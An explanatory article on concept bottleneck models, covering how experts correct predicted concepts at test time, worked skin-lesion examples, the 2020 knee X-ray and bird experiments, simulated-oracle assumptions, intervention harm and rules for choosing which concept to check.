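# Expert correction of model concepts as oversight, and the auditing it still requires

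## How an expert corrects a model's concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its decision in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are properties that a person can recognise in the input, such as a bone spur in an X-ray or the colour of a bird's wing. It then computes the decision from those concepts only. An expert who spots a wrongly predicted concept can correct it and see the decision change immediately, without retraining the model. This is the main reason people propose CBMs for settings where a human has to oversee the machine, especially medicine.

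Computer-vision researchers were already building concept bottleneck models in 2009, before the name existed, to recognise faces and animals. Neural networks that predict the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with modern networks, using knee X-rays and bird photographs, and most later work builds on that version.

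### Two functions and a list of numbers

Let x be the input, for instance the pixels of a photograph. A concept predictor g turns x into a list of k numbers, one for each concept. A label predictor f turns that list into the label, which may be a diagnosis, a severity grade or a species. The whole model is

label = f(g(x))

and f receives no other information about x. Hence "bottleneck". The design rests on a strong assumption, which Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 CBM papers, spell out: given the concepts, the input must have nothing further to add about the label. In practice g is usually a large neural network that nobody can read, and f is usually a weighted sum that anybody can.

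Training needs examples with both concept labels and a final label. Koh and colleagues showed how to convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to k units and adding a penalty whenever a unit departs from its concept label. The label predictor f can learn from the true concept labels or from the concept predictor's outputs, or the two parts can train together on a weighted sum of both errors. The choice matters for correction because an expert feeds true values into f, and only an f trained on true values has received inputs of that kind before.

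In a correction (the papers say "test-time intervention"), the expert replaces one number in the list with the value they judge right. The other numbers stay as they were, and f runs again on the edited list. The concept predictor does not run again, and no weights change. Koh and colleagues stress that the edit changes a value inside the model and nothing in the world. For example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Entering the true value for swelling can still improve the model's grade, though inducing swelling in the patient would not give them arthritis.

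Some networks predict both the concepts and the label directly from the input. Their output can look just like a CBM's, such as a list of findings next to a diagnosis. But editing the findings doesn't change the diagnosis, because the network doesn't use them to predict it.

### A skin lesion, worked through

Take an invented model that estimates the probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a photograph of a lesion. (Real concept-based systems for this task exist. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) describes one in which a vision-language model extracts the concepts and a language model diagnoses from them.) The invented model has three concepts: irregular border, several colours and blue-white veil. The veil, as *CBVLM* (2025) describes it, is an opaque bluish-white area that makes the lesion's surface look hazy. Each concept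 gets a value between 0 for absent and 1 for present, and the label predictor is a weighted sum:

logit = −3 + 2.0 × (irregular border) + 1.5 × (several colours) + 2.5 × (blue-white veil)

The logit is a score that the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) converts into a probability. For one lesion, the concept predictor outputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | Contribution with the veil set to 1 |
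|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Several colours | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Blue-white veil | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Constant | | | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Logit | | | −0.65 | 1.60 |
| Probability of melanoma | | | 0.34 | 0.83 |

The model initially gives melanoma a probability of 0.34. A dermatologist looks at the photograph, sees an obvious veil and sets the value of the veil concept to 1. This raises the logit by 2.25, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by more than nine and brings the probability to 0.83.

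She could have overruled the diagnosis directly. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) consider this kind of user, a doctor who works case by case, and give a reason for correcting the concept instead: the expert may not know how concepts combine into the label. The dermatologist is sure about the veil but may be much less sure how far it should change the diagnosis when the border is irregular and the colour uniform. The model supplies that weighting, so correcting the concept helps only if the model combines concepts well.

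She changed one value but had to check three, because she couldn't know beforehand that the veil was the wrong one. Verification effort is the number of concepts an expert must inspect, whether or not they turn out to be wrong, or the time this takes. Three concepts are easy to inspect, but the standard bird dataset has 112. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) complain that existing CBMs present concepts as a flat, unordered list, so the effort grows in proportion to the list's length.

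Rounding a model's own concept scores to yes or no can change its prediction even when no expert is involved. The values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 become 1, 0 and 0, and the probability drops from 0.34 to 0.27 although no new information has been added. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) isolates this effect by feeding models their own rounded predictions as if an expert had supplied them. For models whose concepts came from an automated procedure, accuracy fell by about as much as it did with the true labels. A correction can therefore make the result worse even when the expert's value is right, because replacing a graded score with a yes or no can itself reduce accuracy.

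### Which models take corrections

Many models do not store a concept as a number between 0 and 1, so a correction has to be translated into the form the model uses. *Measuring What Matters* lists the usual translations. A "label-free" CBM, which learns concepts without human annotation, has unbounded scores, and a correction sets the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. A concept embedding model holds a vector for each concept, and a correction swaps in the vector for "present" or "absent". Deleting a concept can be as simple as writing a zero. The image classifier in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) labelled one picture "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop". The picture contained no such sign, and setting that concept's contribution to 0 corrected the prediction. However, Knab and colleagues point out that a zero is ambiguous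 in many CBMs because it can mean weak evidence, definite absence, or "unknown".

Even a network without a concept layer can accept a form of correction. Laguna and colleagues train a probe, a small extra model that predicts concepts from the network's internal activations. When an expert supplies a concept value, their procedure searches for activations close to the original ones from which the probe would predict that value, then runs the rest of the network on them. The method needs concept labels only for a small validation set.

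As of 2026, concept layers are mostly a feature of image classifiers; more than 80% of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed deal only with images. Some text classifiers have them too. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built classifiers for four text datasets on lists of 208 to 476 concepts that ChatGPT wrote, and also added a concept layer to a model that generates text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (November 2026) places concept summaries at several layers of a text classifier and needs no manual concept labels. In February, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model of the same name with 8 billion parameters, whose users can suppress or amplify single concepts without retraining. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, each prediction sums contributions from more than 33,000 named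 concepts, a larger stock of unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and a residual that holds whatever is left over, so the model is not a strict bottleneck. Most language models have no concept layer, and their developers train them first and look for explanations afterwards.

### Three faults, one of which an override repairs

Suppose the lesion model rates a melanoma as probably harmless. The cause may be a wrong concept value, like the veil value of 0.1 that the override corrected.

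The weight from concept to label can also be wrong. Suppose training had given the veil a weight of 0.5 instead of 2.5, perhaps because few melanomas in the training data had one. The dermatologist sets the veil to 1 as before, but the probability reaches only 0.40. Every concept is now correct and the diagnosis is still wrong, so she has no concept left to correct. She can overrule the diagnosis by hand, but the weight stays at 0.5 for the next patient. With a CBM, a developer can tell poor concept detection from faulty reasoning over correct concepts, which Knab and colleagues count among the main advantages of these models. In an ordinary network, both would show up as the same wrong answer.

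The list may also lack the concept that matters. A lesion might have an even border, one colour and no veil, but have doubled in size since the spring. The correct values are all 0, so the logit is −3 and the probability is 0.05. A harmless mole with the same three zeros also gets 0.05, and no choice of weights could separate the two. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call such a list incomplete and write the condition as H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the label Y remains even when every concept in C is known.

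Designers often respond to an incomplete list of concepts by adding a side channel, a path that carries information from the input to the label without passing through the concepts. This can restore accuracy, but as Koh and colleagues noted early on, it undermines the correction of single concepts, because the side channel may carry its own version of the concept the expert just changed. Leakage is information about the label that reaches the decision through concept scores or side channels without being part of what the concepts mean.

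Correcting a wrong concept value can make the model's prediction worse. Take another melanoma, with an irregular border, one colour and a veil, for which the model outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The colour value is far too high and the veil value far too low. The two errors partly cancel, and the model gives a 0.60 probability of melanoma. The dermatologist notices the colour mistake and sets that value to 0, but leaves the veil value unchanged. The probability falls to 0.28, so an accurate correction has turned a right answer into a wrong one. If she had also corrected the veil value, the probability would have risen to 0.79.

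Verghese and colleagues call the general phenomenon intervention harm. They define it as the average error after correcting a set of concepts minus the average error before, so a worse prediction for one lesion does not establish it. They worry most about partial corrections, because a model may have hundreds of concepts, too many to expect a user to verify. In their experiments, harm was associated with incomplete concept lists. Training a model to perform well after an expert has corrected every concept did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections, but adding a penalty for any single correction that raises the error reduced it substantially.

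### Where correction stops and auditing begins

In a plain CBM, even a successful override corrects only one case. The concept predictor that missed this veil will miss the next one like it, and somebody will have to notice and correct the error again. Knab and colleagues describe an extension that stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar inputs.

Auditors look for faults that recur across cases. In a dataset audit, they check the data and its labels. For the lesion model, they might find veil labels that most dermatologists would dispute, or a clinic that photographed all its melanomas under a bluish lamp. In a concept-set audit, they check which concepts are listed, missing, misnamed or improper. They would presumably notice that the lesion model's concept set omits growth over time, and they might ask whether "several colours" means two or five.

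Corrections can help auditors find the source of a model's errors. If dermatologists raise the veil value in patient after patient, the concept predictor is probably at fault. If they agree with every concept value but keep disputing the diagnosis, the problem is in the weights or the list of concepts, and an auditor can look for lesions with identical, correct concept values but different diagnoses. If such pairs are common, the list is missing a concept, and changing the weights won't help. The record of corrections is incomplete, however, because it includes only the cases in which someone took the time to disagree.

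Good test scores are no substitute for this work. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that validation data may be skewed so that a model relying on spurious correlations still predicts concepts accurately. If the test photographs come from the clinic with the bluish lamp, a predictor that has learned to detect the lamp will score well at detecting veils. No one can judge from a single patient whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is, about 34 in 100 of the lesions it rates at 0.34 will turn out to be melanomas.

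Mislabelled data also affect the evidence that correction works. Most experiments use an oracle, a simulated expert that always returns the dataset's concept label, instead of real experts such as dermatologists or birdwatchers. An oracle doesn't make mistakes from fatigue or misread photographs, which makes correction look more effective than it would be with real experts. It also returns the label when the label is wrong, and the mistake then enters the model as an expert's correction.

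## Knee X-rays and birds: the first experiments, 2020

*Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) described a system that identified birds with a person's help. The user answered its questions about simple visual attributes, and the software combined the answers with its own analysis of the photograph. In 2020, Koh and colleagues instead let the expert overwrite the model's intermediate values, and measured how much its decisions improved. Many later papers reuse their bird task, training schemes and simulated expert.

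### Ten findings in a knee, 112 attributes of a bird

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects data on people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The 4,172 patients each made up to five visits over four years, which gave 36,369 data points, one per knee per visit. The model had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of the disease from 0 to 4. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, which left four levels.

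Radiologists had also scored 18 more specific findings. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. The network had too few examples to learn from, and including these findings made the grading worse. Ten concepts remained: four scores for bone spurs, four for hardened bone and two for a narrowed joint space, each at a different place in the knee. Because cysts were dropped, a radiologist who spots one cannot enter it into the model.

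The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers had answered 312 yes-or-no questions about each photograph, such as whether the wings were black. Their answers were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow photograph. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. The birds therefore have class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, whereas the knees have image-level labels, so two knees of the same grade can show different findings.

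### Three ways to train

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept predictor g and the label predictor f. Here, c is the true concept values, y is the true label, and L is a penalty that grows with the error.

- **Independent:** g learns to predict c from the image, and f learns to predict y from the true c. The two meet only when the model is in use, and f then receives g's predictions.
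- **Sequential:** g learns first, in the same way. Then f learns to predict y from g(x), the predicted concepts, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L(g(x), c) over the training data.

The number λ sets how much weight joint training gives to the concepts relative to the label. At λ = 0, nothing ties the middle layer to the concepts, so the model is an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two tasks, acknowledges that results depend heavily on the choice of λ.

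Koh and colleagues first measured how well the models did without any help. For the knee X-rays they report root mean square error (RMSE), in grade steps for the label and in standard deviations for the concepts. For the birds they report the share of wrong answers.

| | Knee grade, RMSE | Knee concepts, RMSE | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
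| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched a standard network trained on all of it. The bottleneck lowered accuracy on the bird images, by more than six percentage points for the independent and sequential models.

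A calculation in the same paper suggests why concepts might save data. Suppose that all relationships are linear, and that the image reveals nothing about the label beyond what the concepts carry. Call a model's excess error the amount by which it falls short of the best possible predictor. With enough training data,

excess error of the independent model / excess error of the standard model ≤ ((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

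where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input dimensions, σ_C² the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the noise that remains in the label once the concepts are known. If there are a hundred times as many input dimensions as concepts, and the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the label, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are much noisier than the label, it can be close to 1 and the advantage disappears. Real X-rays are not linear, so this only indicates when to expect a benefit.

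### Correcting the knees, then the birds

For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in the same order for every patient. To set that order, they replaced one concept at a time with its true value on the validation set, a portion of the data kept out of training, and measured how much the grading improved. They then ranked the concepts from most to least helpful. The procedure scores each concept alone, so two concepts that carry much the same information could both rank near the top.

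Correcting the first two concepts on this list cut the RMSE of the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, nearly halving the squared error. The experiment replaced these two values in every X-ray, whether or not the model had got them wrong, so a radiologist would have to check two findings per knee instead of ten. With all ten values corrected, the independent model had the lowest error of the three, though it had the highest without correction.

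In the bird experiment, "red wing", "black wing" and so on are separate yes-or-no concepts, but anyone who looks at the wing can answer all of them at once. Koh and colleagues therefore sorted the 112 concepts into 28 groups and corrected a whole group at a time. They chose the groups in random order and acknowledge that many were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Accuracy rose a lot, but only after they had corrected several groups. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that their baseline model needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph to get from around 68% to 90% accuracy.

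Correction helped the independent bird model the most and did not improve the standard joint model. Koh and colleagues suspected that the cause was how they had entered the corrections. In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes unbounded raw scores as input, and they had made corrections by setting these scores to the 5th or 95th percentile. When they retrained the joint model so that f took probabilities between 0 and 1, correction worked better, but the model's error without correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

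### Why a true value can be an unfamiliar input

Koh and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to f having to work with values unlike those it learned from. Suppose, as an invented example, that a knee's grade always equals the severity of its bone spurs, and that g always predicts half the true severity. An f trained on true severities learns a weight of 1, while one trained on g's predictions learns a weight of 2 to compensate. For a knee with severity 1, and therefore grade 1, g predicts a severity of 0.5.

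| | Weight learned | Grade before correction | Grade after the expert enters 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (right) |
| Sequential | 2 | 1 (right) | 2 |

The expert entered the same true value in both models, but it made the sequential model's answer wrong because that model's f had learned to treat 0.5 as "severity 1" and so treats 1 as "severity 2". Real errors are less regular than in this example, and the sequential knee model did improve with correction. But the example reproduces the trade-off that Koh and colleagues found on the knees, where the independent model was worse without corrections and better with all of them. Verghese and colleagues add that a partly corrected list can combine values that would never occur together in a real case, so f may give a wrong answer even if it would do well with the full set of true values.

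Joint training can take this further, because g can change as well as f. If λ is small, the unit meant to predict bone spurs can drift towards whatever helps predict the grade. Koh and colleagues trained such a model on the knees as a control, with λ = 0.01 instead of 1. It predicted the concepts less accurately, and replacing its predictions with the true values made the grading slightly worse. The joint bird model also used λ = 0.01, yet its concepts were accurate, so we can't tell from λ alone whether a model has this problem.

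Concept accuracy doesn't predict whether correction will help either. The joint bird model had the lowest concept error of the three, yet it was the only one that correction failed to improve. On the knees, Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network they used as f with a simple weighted sum. Accuracy on concepts and grades was similar before correction, but correction helped less. In the independent version, unfamiliar inputs can't explain the difference, because f had trained on true values in both cases. Koh and colleagues attribute it to how complicated a rule f can express. One plausible reason is that a grade depends on combinations of findings, which a weighted sum can't represent. This is a problem for oversight, because the weighted sum is the version a person can read. To find out whether correction improves a model, a developer has to correct its concepts and check the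 results.

Later experiments only partly support the ranking of the three schemes. Laguna and colleagues found that all three responded about equally well to correction, on synthetic data and on chest X-rays. In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), the sequential model seemed to lag on the birds. In the same paper's tests on celebrity faces, where the concept list was incomplete, correct values improved the sequential and independent models only slightly.

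The evidence against joint models that pass raw scores to f is more consistent. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) reports that on bird and animal tasks with incomplete concept lists, these models became less accurate the more concepts an expert corrected. This is probably because each correction erased some of the information leaking through the raw scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem, in which joint models' accuracy dips partway through a series of random corrections.

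Developers can address the problem by simulating corrections during training, so that f is also trained on edited lists. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards good predictions after correction. With enough weight on that term, joint models that had not responded to correction began to do so. In *TRACE*, Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses pairs of brain scans to assess whether a tumour is responding to treatment, and found that training it for consistency under correction was important to its performance. Koh and colleagues had no such term in 2020, so any ability their models had to use corrections was a by-product of learning the task.

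### What the oracle took for granted

An oracle, not a radiologist or birdwatcher, supplied every correction in these experiments, and it differed between the two tasks.

For the birds, the oracle looked up the species and returned the concept values that the majority vote had assigned to it, even if the bird in the photograph looked different. Males and females therefore got the same values even in species where their colours differ. To make the test more realistic, Koh and colleagues had the oracle enter 0 for the concepts of any body part that was not visible in the photograph. They call the results "still optimistic" because they assume that experts never misidentify a concept and that birds of one species always share the same concept values.

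The second assumption may matter more than it seems to. With one list of concepts per species, an independent f sees at most 200 different inputs in training, so it is close to a lookup table, and each answer from the oracle rules out some of the rows. In principle, eight yes-or-no answers could be enough, since they can distinguish 256 cases. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) had already tried this on the same photographs, without any computer vision, in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*. When simulated users answered exactly as the species' entry said, accuracy reached 100% within eight questions. With crowdworkers' actual answers, it levelled off at around 20%, which shows how much a result can depend on perfect answers. People disagreed about whether a bird was brown or buff, and a single answer that contradicted the entry eliminated the right species for good. A CBM is less sensitive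 to such errors, because f weighs the concepts and doesn't eliminate a species over one mismatch. Branson and colleagues' system also kept improving once it allowed for human error, but it needed many more questions.

The knee oracle was closer to a real expert. Two radiologists had read each X-ray for the overall grade, with a third to settle certain disagreements, but a single radiologist had scored most of the concepts, so the "true" values include one person's mistakes. Correction still helped. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, and said that finding out would take more careful human studies.

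Even here the oracle had an advantage over a real radiologist. The Osteoarthritis Initiative scored bone spurs and hardened bone only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the dataset records these findings as absent. When the oracle enters a 0 for one of these unscored patients, the 0 reflects only that the patient never reached grade 2, which is close to the answer the model has to give. A radiologist looking at the same X-ray might well report a small, doubtful spur. The paper does not measure how much of the improvement comes from this advantage.

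*Measuring What Matters* counts 123 papers on concept models since 2020, of which 72 used the bird dataset and 6 used the knee X-rays. Papers that kept the 2020 preparation of the bird data, as Singhi and colleagues did, also kept an oracle that supplies concept labels for the species rather than for the individual bird in the photograph.

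## Choosing which concept to check, case by case

Koh and colleagues corrected knee concepts in the same order for every patient and bird concepts in random order. Neither order depends on the image. If a model already predicts with high confidence that a bird's breast is red, and the prediction is correct, asking about the breast wastes the expert's time, even if breast color is informative on average. Later researchers tested rules that pick the next concept separately for each input. Some also tried to get more from each answer by using one correction to update related concepts.

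### Uncertainty, influence and cost

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a procedure that works with an existing CBM without changing its weights. In each round, the system picks a concept by combining uncertainty, influence and cost, the expert supplies the concept's value, and the system updates its prediction. This repeats until a budget runs out.

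Uncertainty matters because an expert's answer is unlikely to change a value that the model predicts with justified confidence. Chauhan and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy −ĉ ln ĉ − (1 − ĉ) ln(1 − ĉ), where ĉ is the concept's predicted value. Entropy peaks at ĉ = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

A concept can be uncertain and still hardly affect the decision, so the procedure also estimates the concept's influence on the label. The expert has not answered yet, so the estimate has to cover both possible answers, each weighted by the probability that the concept predictor gives it:

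expected change = ĉ · |p₁ − p| + (1 − ĉ) · |p₀ − p|

The current probability of the label is p. It would become p₁ if the expert called the concept present, and p₀ if the expert called it absent. (The formula in the paper takes the absolute value after averaging, which lets a possible rise and a possible fall cancel out. The version above counts both.)

The cost of asking depends on who can answer. On a chest X-ray, almost anyone can spot a support device, an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings need a radiologist. After consulting domain experts, Chauhan and colleagues set the costs of easy, moderate and difficult concepts at 1, 3 and 10. They rescaled all three quantities to a common range and computed

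score = α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

The concept with the highest score comes next. A small validation set is enough to tune the weights α, β and γ.

### The lesion model's next question

The invented lesion model gave melanoma a probability of 0.34. The lesion has an irregular border, one colour and a blue-white veil, but the model missed the veil. Suppose that all three questions take the same effort to answer and that the expected change alone decides their order.

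| | Predicted value | Probability if present | Probability if absent | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Several colours | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The rule selects colours first, although the veil is the error that matters. Learning that there is a veil would raise the probability by 0.49, far more than any other answer would. But the model assigns a low probability to a veil, so the rule counts only a tenth of that rise.

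The dermatologist answers that the lesion has one colour, and the probability drops from 0.34 to 0.28, further from the truth. The recalculated scores are 0.09 for the veil and 0.06 for the border, so she checks the veil next, and her answer raises the probability to 0.79. She has checked two concepts instead of three, but stopping after the first would have left the prediction less accurate than it was before she started.

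Small changes to the rule can change the first question. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules with random choice. One measures the expected change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance between probability distributions that gives extra weight to large shifts. Their other rules give these scores for the same lesion:

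| Rule | Border | Colours | Veil | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the concept | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Colours |
| Contribution to the current score | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Border |
| Expected change, by divergence | 0.024 | 0.043 | 0.057 | Veil |
| Expected fall in uncertainty about the label | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.057 | Veil |
| Actual error in the concept value | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Veil |

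The contribution rule multiplies each value by its weight, so it almost never selects a concept that the model wrongly predicts is absent. The last rule needs the true values and can't be used in practice, but it shows roughly how much better a rule could do.

The two rules that put the veil first did so only because the concept predictor's mistake was fairly mild. If it had scored the veil at 0.01 instead of 0.1, every rule that works without the true values would have ranked the veil last. The more confidently a model misses a concept, the less likely an expert following these rules is to check it. Chauhan and colleagues recalibrated the concept probabilities before using them, which helps if the model is overconfident in general but does little in the rare case where a concept with a well-calibrated probability of 0.01 is actually present.

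### How many checks the rules saved

Chauhan and colleagues tested their procedure on bird, knee and chest X-ray datasets, using the dataset labels to simulate an expert. After five questions, they report a gain of 5–10% over competitive baselines in the abstract but 20–25% over any fixed order in the results section, so the size of the advantage is unclear. On the bird dataset, choosing concepts by uncertainty or influence alone beat the fixed order, and combining the two worked better than either. A rule that used the correct label to choose the most helpful concept did noticeably better still.

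Shin and colleagues counted how many bird concepts a simulated expert had to supply to halve the model's error. Choosing concepts at random required 43 of the 112, and the uncertainty rule required 12. Both counts include concepts the model already had right.

The saving is smaller when the expert corrects related concepts in groups, as in the 2020 bird experiment. With group correction, the uncertainty rule required correcting 7 of 28 groups, compared with 11 for random choice. Shin and colleagues suspect that averaging the scores within a group loses useful information. The group figure is still probably the better guide to a person's workload.

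They also set one limit on questions for a whole batch of images, instead of the same limit for each image, so that hard cases could get more questions. This worked better than an equal split under nearly every rule. A radiology department with a stack of scans and an hour of a specialist's time could use the same idea.

Computing the expected change requires running the label predictor 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for a bird. The label predictor is usually tiny, so these runs take little time compared with the expert's work.

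No rule was best everywhere. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concept labels from domain experts, the expected-change rule did best, but it beat random choice by less than the best rules did on the birds. An error of about 29% remained even after the simulated expert had supplied every concept. With sequential or joint training, corrections on these images raised the average error whichever rule chose the concepts. Shin and colleagues suspect that the concept list was too limited. When they hid half the necessary concepts in synthetic data, an error of about 13% remained after full correction, so a better order of questions can't make up for concepts missing from the list.

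Another reason for caution is that some of the measured saving may come from questions that only an oracle can answer, because an uncertainty rule favours concepts that are hard to see. For two bird photographs in Chauhan and colleagues' paper, the fixed order asked about bill shape and wing colour, which were reasonably clear. The case-by-case rule asked about the colour under a tail that lay in shadow and the shape of wings that the bird held closed. The simulated expert could answer because it had the dataset's entry for the species, but a birdwatcher with only the photograph would have the same trouble as the model.

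Entering a zero for a hidden body part, as Koh and colleagues' oracle did, works poorly. When Shin and colleagues tried it on bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern has black wings even when the photograph doesn't show them, so entering a zero wrongly marks them as not black. Someone who can't see the wings should leave the model's prediction unchanged.

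A later rule accounts for how concepts combine. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a sum of shallow decision trees to imitate the label predictor. Each input follows one path through each tree, and each path involves at most three concepts. The expert first checks the concepts on the paths whose contributions differ most between the possible labels.

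On bird photographs with backgrounds unlike those in training, the tree model needed 7 corrections to match the accuracy that a linear model reached after 30. Each correction covers a combination of up to three concepts, so the expert might have to check as many as 21 concepts. The tree model also started with lower accuracy, at 47.9% compared with 51.8% for the linear model. The bird expert was again simulated.

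Shen and colleagues had three PhD students label concepts for two text datasets that had no human concept labels. The students labelled a small set of news items and restaurant reviews that the model had misclassified. One review praised the food and service but complained about loud music. The model predicted a rating of 5 instead of 4, relying heavily on a concept called "Customer Expectations" that the review didn't address. The tree-based rule put that concept in its first group to check, and correcting it fixed the rating. Overall, the rule needed fewer rounds than random choice to repair the predictions, while a ranking based on linear weights did worse than random. However, the test included only predictions already known to be wrong. In practice, an expert would also spend time checking correct ones.

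### Letting one correction update other concepts

In a plain CBM, when an expert enters "white wing", the value for "white belly" stays the same, even though the two often occur together. Singhi and colleagues added a small network that revises the remaining concepts after each correction, which they call concept realignment. The network trains on lists in which a simulated expert has filled in some true values, and it learns to predict the rest. It never overwrites a value that the expert has supplied. The selection rule then uses the revised list, so it doesn't pick a concept that the last answer has already made clear. Realignment helped considerably less when the rule kept using the original values.

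With a simulated expert and the uncertainty rule, the realigned model needed about 16 corrections instead of about 24 to reach 93.9% accuracy on birds, with each correction covering a whole group of concepts. On a dataset of 50 animal classes, it needed 12 instead of 19 to reach 98%. The gains on celebrity faces were small. That model had only eight concepts, some of them noisy, and its accuracy stayed below 38% even with all eight corrected.

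Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the relations between concepts into the model itself. The model predicts a logit for each concept, together with a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together. When an expert corrects concept i, every other concept j moves by a standard formula for the normal distribution:

new logit of j = old logit of j + (covariance of i and j / variance of i) × (corrected logit of i − old logit of i)

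Suppose the lesion model worked this way, with a ratio of 0.3 between the veil and several colours. The dermatologist marks the veil as present, and the model moves it from 0.1 to 0.95, a shift of 5.14 in the logit. The logit for several colours then rises by 1.54, taking its value from 0.20 to 0.54. Lesions with a veil may well have several colours more often than others, but this one has a single colour, so a correct override has made a correct value wrong. She can prevent this by also entering the colour, but that means checking another concept.

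Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that corrections brought steeper gains than in plain CBMs on synthetic data, birds and everyday objects, especially over the first few corrections. They plot these gains as curves but don't report how many corrections were saved. Their expert was simulated too, and they say human error needs further research.

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, using the normalised area under the bird accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over every possible number of corrections. A plain CBM scored 0.955 and a stochastic one 0.967. Their own version, which adds the covariance to an existing CBM and freezes the rest of the model, scored 0.968, or 0.970 when its training included simulated corrections. The differences look small partly because every model's accuracy levels off near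 the top of the curve. Without simulated corrections, their version took about 12 minutes to train, while a stochastic model built from scratch took more than two hours. A hospital could also switch the addition off and recover the original model's exact predictions, which Hoffmann and colleagues suggest would matter if a regulator had already approved that model.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a side channel, so that correcting a concept also shifts the side channel's values to the extent that the two vary together. With the bird list cut from 112 concepts to 22, the model identified 68.2% of the birds before any correction, compared with 49.0% for a stochastic CBM without a side channel. Its accuracy passed 90% once a simulated expert had supplied all 22 concepts in random order.

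This result depended heavily on training the model to predict well after corrections. Without that training, a model with a large side channel of 500 values barely responded to corrections. On the animal images, the first few corrections slightly lowered the overall quality of concept predictions before later ones raised it, so the harm from spreading a correction isn't limited to invented lesions. Marcou and colleagues don't report the number of corrections saved either.

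All these models learn from data which concepts go together, and data can contain misleading associations. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, had a radiologist specify the relations instead. The radiologist filled in a table of 11 findings and six diagnostic labels, marking each link as strong, weak or absent. The model reasons from disease to finding:

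P(finding k is present) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) · ∏ (1 − ηⱼₖ)

The product runs over the diseases j that the patient has, ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j to finding k, and λₖ allows for findings with no listed cause. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each disease given the predicted findings.

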